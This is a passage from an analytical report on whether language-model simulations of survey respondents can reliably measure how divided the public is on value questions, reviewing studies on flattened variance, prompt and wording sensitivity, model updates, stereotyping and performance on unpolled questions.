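Wang and colleagues tried replacing labels such as "a Black man" with names that readers associate with a group, such as Darnell Pierre. The answers often came closer to those of real Black men and women, but differences remained. They also found that raising the temperature reduced the flattening without removing it. They accept that simulation may usefully supplement human participants, for example in a pilot study.

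### Would richer personas or more training help?

Defenders of simulated polls can reply that these errors come from thin descriptions of people, and that a model with better information wouldn't have to rely on stereotypes. The best evidence comes from the interview-based twins of Park and colleagues. According to Wang's literature review, these twins had smaller accuracy gaps between racial and ideological groups than personas built from demographics alone.

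More information of the same kind seems to help less. In the European study, adding demographic and political details to the country's name brought no consistent improvement, and Verasight concludes that more information does not reliably help. Pew gave each of its twins 71 earlier answers, and errors were still larger for Republicans and Black adults, although we can't tell from this how large they would have been without those answers. A person's own account of an issue may be more useful than several more facts about their household.

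Fine-tuning a model on answers from members of each group might correct the skew more directly. Wang cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which fine-tuning brought simulated distributions closer to those in two global surveys, but the models remained weaker on questions they had not seen. In work by Orlikowski and colleagues, fine-tuned models improved mainly by learning the habits of the particular people in the data, and much less by learning how demographic groups differ. Such a model might not do much better at predicting other people in the same groups. Verasight also reports difficulties with its own fine-tuning.

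Both methods need answers from the people models currently misrepresent, and some of them are hard to reach. Santurkar and colleagues think that widowed people and frequent churchgoers may be difficult to recruit through the companies that supply raters to AI developers. An operator who uses the same companies to recruit interviewees or collect training data could miss them again.

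## Does the result change with the wording, the model or the date?

Running a simulated poll involves many choices that have nothing to do with what the public thinks, such as the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the personas and the version of the model. A gauge is usable only if harmless changes to these details don't move a question across the threshold for escalation. If that threshold is a minority share of 20 percent, a new phrasing that moves the share from 18 to 23 percent matters because it causes the system to escalate the question, but a move from 35 to 42 percent doesn't change the decision.

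A stable gauge can still be inaccurate, as one that scored every question as settled would be. But if two harmless variations of the same poll give opposite results, at least one result is wrong, and the operator can't tell which.

### The same poll, three months later

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first broad critiques of simulated polling. The researchers had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 people who had taken part in the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020. Each persona included the person's age, gender, race, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model then rated how warmly that person felt toward 16 groups, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers simulated each person 30 times, which gave about 3.6 million ratings, and compared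 the results with the human answers for the 11 groups that both surveys covered.

The average simulated ratings were fairly close to the human ones, and the groups ranked in largely the same order of popularity. But the simulated ratings varied less than people's did, especially for racial and religious groups. Partisans' preference for their own side over the other had a standard deviation of 16.1 points in the simulation and 31.4 among real partisans, so the simulated variance was only about a quarter of the real variance. A researcher relying on the simulated figures would conclude that 16 respondents were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in partisan hostility since 2012, whereas a calculation from the human figures gives 129.

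Bisbee and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how much each characteristic, such as age or income, changes a rating when the others stay the same. Of these estimates, 48 percent differed significantly between the simulated and human data, and 32 percent of those had the opposite sign. An operator using the simulation to find out which kinds of people disagree would therefore get the direction wrong for about 15 percent of the estimates.

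The results also depended on the prompt. Leaving out a persona's politics greatly increased the errors for political parties, gay people and Muslims, which is understandable because the model had less information. Changing "You are" to "I am" at the start of the description also affected the results, which is harder to justify. This reduced the exaggeration of hostility between parties but increased the overall errors.

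To test whether the results were stable over time, they ran one simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June ratings differed from the April ones by about as much as random variation would explain. OpenAI then updated the model on June 25, and the July ratings followed a different pattern:

July rating = 19 + 0.75 × April rating.

On average, a rating of 10 in April became 26.5 in July, and a rating of 90 became 86.5. If two camps had given those ratings in April, the gap between them would have shrunk from 80 points to 60 by July. A change in public opinion could not have caused this, because the prompt placed every persona in 2019.

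### Letters and typing errors

A model's answer can depend on the letter next to an option. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models without assigning personas, and recorded the probability each model gave to "A", "B" and so on. They then shuffled the options, so a model that responded only to the content would choose each letter equally often. Every model showed a substantial bias connected with the letter A, and some of the smaller ones gave the same letter almost every time. Instruction tuning didn't noticeably reduce the bias.

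The standard remedy for order effects is to average the answers over all possible orders of the options, but this can produce spurious disagreement. Suppose a model always picks option A on a yes/no question. Its answer is yes whenever "yes" is listed first and no whenever "no" is. The average is an even split, so the question gets the highest possible score for division, although the model's answers depended only on the order of the options.

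In the census test too, the normalised entropy of the untuned models after averaging was close to 1 on every question, including whether a person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. The tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. A gauge built this way would wrongly show division on many questions where most people agree. The simulated publics in Pew's test disagreed too little, so an operator can't assume that all methods err in the same direction.

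Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer another explanation for some of the results about whose opinions models reflect. Santurkar and colleagues had found that untuned models best matched people with low incomes and people with moderate views, and poorly represented widowed people and people over 65. In the survey data, low-income people and moderates spread their answers more evenly across the options than other groups in their demographic categories, while widowed people and people over 65 spread theirs least evenly. A model that answered at random would therefore produce the same pattern. This weakens the early evidence that models favour particular groups, but it doesn't explain the larger errors for Republicans and Black adults among Pew's digital twins.

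People's answers also shift with the form of a question, but in ways that pollsters have studied for decades. People tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, they may answer differently when a question says "forbid" instead of "not allow", and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models shift in the same ways, using 2,578 pairs of questions, each with an original and an altered version. Some alterations were of kinds known to change people's answers, and others were typing errors that people read past.

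None of the nine Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models tested reproduced all five human patterns, and all nine models' answers shifted significantly with some of the typing errors. Llama 2 models trained on human preferences were less affected than their untuned versions by the changes that affect people, but more affected by typing errors. When a typing error significantly affected both versions, the effect was on average 81 percent larger in the trained one.

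People who are confident in their opinions are less easily swayed by wording. Tjuatja and colleagues found no relationship, in seven of the nine models, between how split the answers were and how far altering the question moved them. A low contestedness score from such a model would therefore not suggest that the score was stable. The researchers took the human patterns from earlier work and did not poll people on the altered questions, so they could compare the direction of the models' shifts with people's, but not the size.

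A gauge can also fail by giving the same result when the meaning of a question changes. Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios so that they looked similar but meant something different. People changed their judgments, but the models' ratings barely changed. A gauge with this fault might give the same score to ending a patient's life whether or not the patient asked to die.

### Hundreds of defensible set-ups

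Those tests used models from 2024 or earlier. Later studies don't repeat them exactly, but they give little reason to think newer models are free of the problem. In the 2026 tests by Jang and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o's survey answers still shifted with the order of the options and the phrasing of the question.

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had answered one set of questions about whether the world is just and another about their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. Cummins ran the simulation in 252 ways, combining nine models with different temperature or reasoning-effort settings, amounts of personal detail and ways of presenting the questions. A researcher could defend most of these choices. The models included small versions of GPT-5, and Cummins found no advantage for newer models.

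Among the real participants, scores on the two sets correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate set-up used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature lowered the correlation to 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and to −0.18 at 1.5.

The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split the participants into random halves, the halves typically differed by 0.24, close to the simulations' typical error of 0.26. So the study doesn't show that a simulation is worse than a very small survey. But every set-up simulated the same people, and results varied just as widely among set-ups with the temperature at zero, where chance has little influence. Most of the variation therefore probably came from the researcher's choices.

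The results were also unstable for the distribution of answers, which a gauge of division depends on. For the questions about justice, the average distance between simulated and human scores was 19 percent of the scale's length, compared with 5 percent between two halves of the human sample. For most set-ups, the distance was between 4 and 36 percent. How well a set-up reproduced the distribution for one set of questions was almost no help in predicting how well it did on the other. If that holds more widely, a set-up that works for theft and abortion may not work for the next question.

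Cummins then returned to the interview test from *Out of One, Many*, in which GPT-3 had reproduced how people's answers to different questions go together. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns was 0.72 in the original study, but ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across Cummins's 53 usable set-ups. A researcher who tried only one could have judged the method a success or a failure, depending on the set-up.

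### Two models, two publics

The Pew Research Center had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 simulate the same 6,700 people from its January 2026 survey. It ran GPT-5.1 on March 2–3 and Opus on March 9–12 and April 7–10 (*Appendix B*, 2026). The average errors were similar, at 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus, but the two models were accurate on almost entirely different questions. The table shows four of Pew's questions. The minority shares come from Pew's percentages, and the last two columns apply a threshold of 20 percent.

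| Question | Minority share, people | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 | Verdict with Opus | Verdict with GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied or dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 31% | 30% | 0% | Contested | Settled |
| Own side in politics wins or loses more often | 37% | 37% | 0% | Contested | Settled |
| Clear solutions exist to most big issues | 44% | 25% | 43% | Contested | Contested |
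| Republicans only: must Republicans in Congress support Trump's policies? | 38% | 19% | 27% | Settled | Contested |

The real public was divided on all four questions. Using GPT-5.1 as the gauge would miss two of these disputes, and using Opus would miss one. On the last question, the two models also produced opposite majorities. Among Republicans simulated by GPT-5.1, 73 percent said that members of Congress must support the president's policies, compared with 19 percent of those simulated by Opus and 38 percent of real Republicans.

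On some questions, either model would lead to the same conclusion about whether the public is divided. Both showed a divided public on whether abortion should be legal, although GPT-5.1 showed slightly more people against than for. But if the four answers, from "legal in all cases" to "illegal in all cases", are scored 1 to 4, the variance is 0.89 for real people, 0.64 for GPT-5.1 and 0.45 for Opus. Pew Research Center found that GPT-5.1 generally tended towards the ends of scales and Opus towards the middle, so a threshold set for one model's variance would not suit the other.

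Pew found no topic or type of question on which either model consistently did better than the other, so its findings give an operator no basis for choosing between them by topic.

### Choosing the wording and choosing the verdict

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its AI system may draft a rule on assisted dying. It puts the question to 200 personas in four ways, and repeating the poll doesn't change any of the four results.

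| Wording | In favour | Against | Minority share | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should the law allow doctors to help dying patients end their lives?" | 156 | 44 | 22% | Escalates |
| The same question with "no" listed first | 166 | 34 | 17% | Drafts the rule |
| "Should the law forbid doctors to help dying patients end their lives?" | 142 | 58 | 29% | Escalates |
| "Do you agree that dying patients should be free to get a doctor's help to end their lives?" | 180 | 20 | 10% | Drafts the rule |

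All four wordings concern the same policy, and each would look reasonable by itself. Whoever chooses the wording can therefore choose whether people get to decide the question. Without falsifying any data, a manager who wants to avoid a long consultation can use the fourth wording, and an opponent who wants to delay the policy can use the third.

Simulated polls make this kind of search very cheap. At the price Sun and colleagues paid for GPT-3.5, 200 answers cost less than three cents. If each new wording independently had a one in five chance of reversing the verdict, someone who tried ten would have an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one that reversed it. Cummins similarly warns that this freedom could let researchers reach essentially any result.

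The problem can also arise when no one is trying to manipulate the result. In everyday use, the question would come from a user's request or the system's summary of it, and two users who want to know the same thing may phrase it differently.

### What the usual remedies leave unsolved

Human polls depend on wording too, as the experiment with the invented "Public Affairs Act" showed, so a gauge that used them would also give different verdicts on some close questions. It is therefore unreasonable to expect simulated polls to be perfectly stable, but that doesn't excuse shifts caused by typing errors, option letters or a software update. Bisbee and colleagues add that the effects of changing a prompt are harder to predict than those of changing a survey question, which makes them harder for an operator to avoid.

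Another remedy is to average over many prompts, which Jang and colleagues did in a limited form by varying the prompt between personas. Suppose every prompt shares an error of b points, and each also has its own random error with a standard deviation of s. The typical error of an average over n prompts is then

√(b² + s²/n).

If b and s are both 10 points, a single prompt has a typical error of 14.1 points. Averaging 25 prompts reduces the error to 10.2 points, and adding more prompts can't bring it below 10. Averaging worked well for one result in Cummins's study, where the mean correlation across all set-ups was 0.21, close to the human figure of 0.26. But averaging Pew's two models would have made the estimate worse on the question about satisfaction with the country. Opus was almost exactly right at 70 percent dissatisfied, but its average with GPT-5.1 is 85 percent, so the gauge would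 fail to show that the public is divided.

Averaging also requires someone to decide which prompts to include. In the hospital example, the minority share averages 19.5 percent across the four wordings, so the system drafts the rule. Without the fourth wording, the average is 22.7 percent and the system escalates.

A stricter rule would escalate a question if any wording scored above the threshold. A manager could then no longer avoid a consultation by adding a favourable wording. But if a settled question had a 5 percent chance of scoring above the threshold on each of 20 independent wordings, it would have a 64 percent chance of being escalated unnecessarily.

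The operator can also fix the protocol in advance, including the model, the settings, the personas and a rule for turning any request into a survey question. This prevents anyone from choosing a set-up after seeing the results, and Cummins recommends it for research. But a fixed protocol can still be inaccurate, and whoever writes the rule for wording questions still has a lot of influence.

Cummins suggests choosing the set-up that best matches half of the human data and testing it on the other half before committing to it. When he tried this on the interview test, the chosen set-up did almost as well on the second half, with a correlation of 0.80, as on the first, where it was 0.88. In the study of 85 people, however, the best set-up's error grew from 0.003 to 0.38. The method therefore needs a fairly large human sample, and Cummins asks why researchers who can collect such a sample would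 not simply use that instead.

A fixed protocol also depends on the model remaining available. The version of ChatGPT that Bisbee and colleagues first used was accessible only until September 2023. An operator can avoid this by storing a copy of an open model, but the public's views will change while the model stays the same. Pew Research Center reports that President Trump's approval had fallen to 34 percent by April 2026, but the twins' estimate was 46 percent, the same as in January. Approval among Pew's human respondents was last that high in early 2025.

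## Does it work on questions that have never been polled?

An operator who can look up a recent poll on euthanasia has little need to simulate one. A simulated poll is most useful when nobody has asked the question, but then there are no human answers to check it against. The operator can only test the simulation on old questions and hope that it does as well on new ones. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the model gets the old questions right.

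### Recall, inference and stereotype

New technology raises value questions, such as whether it is wrong for a politician to give a speech that an AI system wrote. A model could get the right percentages for such a question in several ways.

- Recall: the training text contains a published poll on the question, and the model repeats the result.
- Inference: the training text contains no such poll, but it does contain a lot about related attitudes, such as whether people mind human speechwriters and how they feel about AI. The model combines these into an estimate.
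- Stereotype: the model links a group to a position and gives that position to nearly all its members, for instance by having every older person object.

A model might infer opinion on a new question from related attitudes. Suppose 70 percent of people dislike AI-written text from public figures, and 80 percent of those people would object to the speech, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The estimate is then that 59 percent of people would object (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1). It is accurate if the related attitudes predict the new one.

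You can't tell from a correct figure on an old question whether the model recalled a poll, relied on a stereotype, or inferred the answer, but the difference matters for new questions. Recall can't help with a question that has never been polled. Stereotypes work when groups take the positions people expect of them, but fail on issues that divide a group internally. Only inference gives an operator good reason to trust the model's estimate on a question that nobody has asked.

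### Signs of stereotyping on familiar questions

In an unfinished draft, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) looked at what models rely on when they play American voters. They used 30 policy questions on abortion, guns, health care, immigration, trade and the environment from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, which about 17,700 people had answered. The abstract gives the number of models as 18, but the tables list about 30.

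They chose 2021 because they were reasonably certain that every model's training data reached that far. The models therefore had a good chance of recalling the survey results, but their estimates were often too far off to have come from memory alone. Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the two models with the lowest median error, was typically off by 6.5 points on the share of people who supported a policy. Its worst error was 38 points, and it got the majority's position wrong on a fifth of the issues.

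To see what the models used instead, the researchers fitted separate regressions to the human and simulated answers, using characteristics such as party, race and age as predictors, and compared the weights. The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately.

A simulation can be roughly right about the public as a whole but far off for each party. The median error for Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, was 6.7 points for all respondents, but 20 points for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, as they did when Sun and colleagues simulated the 2020 vote.

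Shor and colleagues also conclude that models do much worse on rarer groups. Their detailed figures come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which identified the majority view among Black Republicans on only half of the issues, compared with 80 percent for Republicans as a whole. But its average error was slightly smaller for Black Republicans, at 27 points versus 30. The survey included only 121 Black Republicans, so by chance it could have shown the wrong majority on some closely divided issues. These results are weak evidence that rarity itself makes the errors larger.

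In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo received the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 different orders. Support for a total ban on abortion ranged from 11 to 23 percent, enough to cross a 20 percent threshold. Random variation between runs could explain that range, but not the range of 13 to 32 percent on an item about abortion and the mother's life. The standard deviation on that item was 3.7 points, while chance alone would produce at most about 3 points (√(0.227 × 0.773 / 200)).

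### Filling gaps and predicting new questions

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of opinion prediction. Imputation estimates the answers of respondents who skipped a question. Retrodiction estimates answers for years when the survey left out a question it included in other years. Unasked opinion prediction estimates answers to a question the survey never included. A gauge for new questions has to do the last of these.

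Researchers trained a model on answers to the General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021. It represents each question, respondent and year as a list of 50 numbers, and combines the three lists into a probability that the respondent agrees. A language model produces the question's list from its wording. The model learns the lists for respondents and years from the survey answers, so each respondent's list reflects that person's answers to other questions.

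Kim and Lee describe the model's performance as modest on questions the General Social Survey had never asked. The results were strong for retrodiction, which means estimating answers for years when the survey left a question out. The model's estimates for those years matched polls by other organisations, and when Kim and Lee hid answers the survey had collected, the model recovered them well. They used it to reconstruct missing trends, such as the rise in support for same-sex marriage.

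The design suggests this is because the model can learn directly which respondents tend to agree with a question if people have answered it in some years. For a question that has never been asked, the model can only use the wording to relate it to other questions. Two questions can have similar wording and still divide people differently, as "should doctors be allowed to end a patient's life?" and "should doctors be allowed to end a patient's treatment?" probably would.

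Unlike most simulated polls, Kim and Lee's model was trained on many real answers from the people it was predicting. It also only had to predict whether they would agree or disagree, which is easier than predicting their answers on a five-point scale. Its results were still modest, and that is a poor sign for a gauge that starts from a few demographic facts.

### A war, masked officers and data centres

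The Pew Research Center's 2026 comparison included questions about recent events. For the March and April surveys, Pew started the simulations the day after the human answers came in, so the model was very unlikely to have had access to the results. But each digital twin was given 71 earlier answers from the person it simulated, which provided a lot of information for inferring the new ones.

The table shows some of Pew Research Center's results for Claude Opus 4.6. Several concern the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran that began on February 28, 2026. To calculate the minority share, the table counts everyone who did not give the stated answer as one group.

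| Answer | Group | People | Twins | Minority share, people | Minority share, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is acceptable to film immigration officers | All adults | 74% | 86% | 26% | 14% |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | All adults | 36% | 48% | 36% | 48% |
| Approve of US strikes on Iran | Republicans | 67% | 93% | 33% | 7% |
| The US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | Republicans | 65% | 94% | 35% | 6% |
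| The conflict will make Iranians worse off | Democrats | 56% | 94% | 44% | 6% |

With a threshold of 20 percent, the gauge would correctly escalate the question about the strikes for the whole public. It would miss the dispute over filming officers, as it did the one over officers' face coverings. It would also miss all three divisions within parties. About a third of Republicans did not approve of the strikes, but the twins made opposition in that party look negligible. One would expect this if the model had inferred which party would favour a Republican president's war and then attributed that view to nearly everyone in it.

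Some estimates were accurate. The twins put Democrats' approval of the strikes at 9 percent, the same as the human figure. Opus missed the face-coverings question by 21 points, but Pew Research Center lists it among the questions on which at least one model came within 5 points, so GPT-5.1 must have come that close.

Newness alone doesn't explain the errors, either. The three surveys contained more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before, and the average error on them was 12 points, the same as for all questions. The average error on questions Pew was asking for the first time therefore can't have been much higher. This suggests that an operator can estimate the gauge's typical error on new questions from its error on old ones. But the operator can't tell from that average which estimates are off by 2 points and which by 30.

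It also suggests that twins rely little on memorized polls. A model answering as one retired teacher in Ohio has no obvious way to use a national percentage, even if it has memorized one. A model asked to describe the whole distribution can use that percentage, so it may lose more accuracy than twins do when a question is new.

### Verasight's tests

Verasight found a sharper contrast between familiar and unfamiliar questions. The company sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulated surveys do badly. But it publishes its prompts and question wordings, and its main finding is similar to Pew's.

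In its first study, Verasight tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on an issue that arose after the model's training data ended. The question was whether people would rather limit local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes, or leave the rules unchanged. The model simulated the answers of 1,500 real respondents. Its results were fairly close on familiar political questions, but on zoning it got the most popular answer wrong, overstated support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers.

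In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) then tried to improve Verasight's method with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning, voting records and each person's view of tariffs. The version that best predicted which party people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections came within one point, but it was the least accurate of those tested on Trump's approval. Even with all the additions, the error was 11.3 points on whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status. Morris, Leff and Enns conclude that researchers can't know in advance whether a given model or prompt will reduce the error.

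For Verasight's fourth report, researchers from across the industry submitted their own questions, and the company put them to 2,000 adults and a matched simulated sample. A later Verasight summary of what appears to be the same study reports 52 questions, on subjects from health care to technology, and an average error of 14.5 points across their 305 answer options.

In its most elaborate attempt, called THESEUS, Verasight built 1,000 simulated adults from census records and used about 15,000 past interviews to predict their politics. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each simulated adult was to choose each answer to 16 questions.

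| Question | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress | 1.8 |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 |
| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of taxpayers' money? | 4.6 |
| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 |
| Deport all undocumented immigrants? | 9.2 |
| Which trade-off to make in the federal budget | 11.0 |
| How much people have heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

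Verasight says the good results came from questions whose answers follow from stable political identity. That fits the errors in the table better than the age of the question does. The Iran operation was recent, but opinion on it followed party lines, and the error was fairly small. Statehood for Washington is an old proposal, and the error was almost twice as large. The prompt also told the model to infer each person's positions from their party and ideology. This method gives the model little information when an issue has not yet become partisan, and many value questions raised by new technology start out nonpartisan.

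Giving the model current news as a remedy made most of the results worse. The simulated respondents' answers moved toward the national picture in the news summary and became more alike. This is particularly bad for a gauge of division, because it removes the disagreement the operator wants to measure.

### When people have not made up their minds

A simulation could perfectly predict the results of a poll on a new question and still mislead the operator, because people may not yet have a settled view. The poll would then partly record non-attitudes (answers given without a real opinion behind them), and the division it finds may not last.

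AI-written speeches are a good example. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, reports on a Pew survey about how people would react to learning that AI had a part in something, such as a speech, a song or a news article. Reactions leaned negative in all seven situations surveyed, but many people expressed no opinion either way.

Suppose 35 of 100 people object to an AI-written speech, 15 don't mind and 50 have no view. With a threshold of 20 percent, the gauge escalates the question whether or not "no view" counts as an answer. But these figures are compatible with very different opinions ten years later. People may have grown used to such speeches, as they have to human speechwriters, and only 10 in 100 may object. Or the parties may have taken opposite sides after a scandal, leaving the public evenly split.

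Opinion can also move from apparent agreement to division. General attitudes to AI have already shifted. According to a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, 52 percent of Americans are more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Another 37 percent are equally concerned and excited, and some of them could presumably still shift toward either concern or excitement.

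Whether current or future division matters more depends on the use. An assistant answering a question today mostly needs to know how people feel now. A hospital adopting a policy for the next ten years has more reason to care about the objections patients will raise once they have experienced it. No poll can measure those objections yet, but a human poll can at least show how many people are undecided.

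Simulations are poor at showing how many people have not considered an issue. Pew asked how much people had heard about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services. Among real adults, 26 percent had heard nothing at all, 49 percent a little and 25 percent a lot. The figures for their simulated twins were 3, 94 and 3 percent. Verasight tried to solve the problem by telling THESEUS how often to answer "don't know", which was 18 to 35 percent of the time for policies that most people have not considered. For a new question, however, the operator would have to guess whether most people have considered it.

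### What would show that inference works

Defenders of simulated polls can reply that people's attitudes are correlated, so a good enough model should be able to infer a new opinion from old ones. They are right about the correlation. In the Taiwanese study, a conventional method predicted people's answers much better when it also had their answers to 28 other questions. Toubia (2025) describes digital twins of more than 2,000 people, built from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins matched 72 percent of the answers that the researchers had held back, or 88 percent after allowing for people's own inconsistency.

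As in the Taiwanese study, though, holding back a person's answer doesn't make the question new. Better evidence would come from questions that pollsters first ask after the model's training data ends, with the predictions fixed before anyone sees the results.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a test with this timing on 14 US Senate races. The company made its forecasts with OpenAI's GPT-6-sol and 1,000 personas per state, and froze them five weeks before the vote. The forecasts missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight), while polling averages from the same day missed by 6.4. The simulation was right about the winner in 9 of the 14 races, compared with 10 for the polls. It generally got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but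 made them too small, and it was least accurate for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

Since the results did not exist when the model answered, recall of them can't explain its performance. But voting for a Democrat or a Republican is a very familiar kind of choice, and party stereotypes go a long way toward predicting it. To show inference, a test would need issues on which the parties have not taken positions. It should also compare the model with a simple rule that uses only party and ideology:

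skill = 1 − (model's error / simple rule's error).

If the rule is off by 10 points on average and the model by 8, the skill is 0.2. A skill near 0 would mean the model predicts no better than the stereotype. A test of the gauge should measure errors in the contestedness score, not in the average answer.

Such a test would need a fair number of questions, because a gauge that classified nine out of ten new questions correctly could still plausibly have a true success rate as low as about 55 percent. Published results can also enter the training data of later models, so each new model would need new questions and new human answers. The operator would have to wait for both before relying on the model.

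## Can models tell divided questions from settled ones?

A simulated poll that understates disagreement on every question can still be useful if it ranks the questions correctly by how divided people are. If real minority shares of 5, 20 and 45 percent come out of the simulation as 0.5, 2 and 9 percent, an operator who knows how far the simulation shrinks disagreement can lower the threshold from 15 percent to 1.5 percent. The simulated answers will then lead to the same decisions as real ones.

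This fails when a divided question scores the same as a settled one, as one did in the Pew Research Center's test, but a few such examples can't show how often models get the order wrong. For that, researchers need a measure that covers many questions and doesn't depend on whether each percentage is right.

### Order and distance

One such measure is variance correlation. For each question, the researcher computes the variance of people's answers and the variance that the model predicts, and then correlates the two across all the questions. On yes/no questions, the formula is

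variance correlation = corr(p(1 − p), p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p is the share of people who say yes and p̂ is the model's estimate of that share. A value of 1 means that predicted disagreement rises exactly in line with real disagreement, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship between them.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure alongside the distance between the two distributions, which is |p − p̂| on a yes/no question. The two measures can favour different simulations. The percentages in the invented example below are minority shares on whether a person may keep a lost wallet and whether the law should allow assisted dying.

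| | Lost wallet | Assisted dying | Average distance | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% | | |
| Simulation A | 1% | 8% | 15.5 points | 1 |
| Simulation B | 22% | 18% | 12 points | −1 |

Simulation B is closer to the real percentages, but it makes the wallet question look more divisive than assisted dying, so no threshold would escalate assisted dying without also escalating the wallet question. Simulation A has larger errors but puts the two questions in the right order, and a threshold of 5 percent separates them.

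With only two questions, the correlation is always exactly 1 or −1 (unless their variances are equal), because a straight line fits any two points. The measure is therefore informative only across many questions, and it depends heavily on which questions are chosen. Almost any model would score well on a list of slavery, theft, euthanasia and abortion, even if it couldn't distinguish a 90–10 split from a 70–30 split.

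Variance correlation also treats an 80–20 split the same as a 20–80 split. Which side is larger would matter in a forecast, but it doesn't matter for a gauge, which is used only to decide whether to escalate a question.

### Nineteen moral questions in Singapore

The most direct evidence comes from *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered survey questions as 2,012 people in Singapore who had taken part in the World Values Survey. The model received 14 facts about each person, such as age, religion, ethnicity and job, and answered 30 times as that person. Eight of the 27 questions concerned the effects of immigration. The other 19 asked how justifiable something is, from 1 ("never") to 10 ("always").

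The simulated answers were less spread out than people's on every question. On average, their standard deviation was 24 percent of the human one. The average variance on the 19 moral questions, calculated from the published figures, was 4.96 for people and 0.75 for the simulated answers, a loss of 85 percent. The best models in the Taiwanese study, which had much more information about each person, lost only about 30 percent.

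The table shows the standard deviations for eight of the moral questions.

| Is it justifiable? | People | Simulation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 3.17 | 1.18 | 37% |
| Homosexuality | 2.99 | 2.08 | 70% |
| The death penalty | 2.99 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Divorce | 2.86 | 1.24 | 43% |
| Suicide | 2.26 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Benefit fraud | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Fare evasion | 1.66 | 0.38 | 23% |
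| Theft | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0% |

Despite these losses, the simulation mostly ranked the questions correctly by spread. Calculated from the full list of standard deviations, the rank correlation (Spearman's) between the human and simulated spread on the 19 moral questions is 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order. The variance correlation, calculated from the same list, is 0.72. It is lower because it also depends on the size of the differences, and the simulation kept far more of the spread on homosexuality than on the death penalty.

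With the right threshold, the gauge would have done well on these questions, but an operator would need the human answers to find that threshold. The standard deviations of people's answers fall into two groups, with a gap between fare evasion at 1.66 and benefit fraud at 2.20. If questions above 2 count as contested, 11 of the 19 are contested. With the same cutoff on the simulated answers, the gauge would escalate only homosexuality. With a cutoff of 0.4, it would escalate 10 of the 11 contested questions and none of the eight settled ones. That cutoff lies in a narrow gap between the simulated standard deviations for fare evasion (0.38) and suicide (0.42).

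This gauge would miss only one dispute, the one over benefit fraud. All the simulated respondents called benefit fraud never justifiable, as they did theft, but the variance of real people's answers was about four times as large for benefit fraud as for theft.

The simulated disagreement may also have contributed little to the ranking. When nearly everyone condemns an act, nearly all the answers are 1, so a low average means a small spread. Ranking the 19 questions by simulated average alone gives a correlation of 0.92 with the human spread, slightly better than ranking them by simulated spread. An operator might have done as well by asking the model once how acceptable Singaporeans find each act, without simulating 60,360 respondents. That shortcut would fail on a list that included acts almost everyone approves of, such as helping a neighbour, because these have high averages but little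 disagreement.

The immigration questions don't have this pattern, and the simulation did worse on them. All eight divided people about equally, with standard deviations between 0.79 and 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 2, where the highest possible standard deviation is 1. In the simulation, the standard deviation was about 0.5 on whether immigration increases crime. It was zero on whether immigration gives people from poor countries a better living, because every simulated respondent agreed that it does. A gauge could easily escalate the first question and treat the second as settled, although people were almost equally divided on both.

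Lam and colleagues suggest that the model correctly identified homosexuality as the one moral issue that divides Singaporeans. But people's answers were just as spread out on the death penalty, and slightly more so on euthanasia. The spread in the model's simulated answers may reflect how much people argue about an issue in public, which training text records, more than how differently they answer surveys. For example, few people defend benefit fraud in print, but some evidently excuse it in surveys. If this explanation is right, models would be best at finding disputes that newspaper readers already know about.

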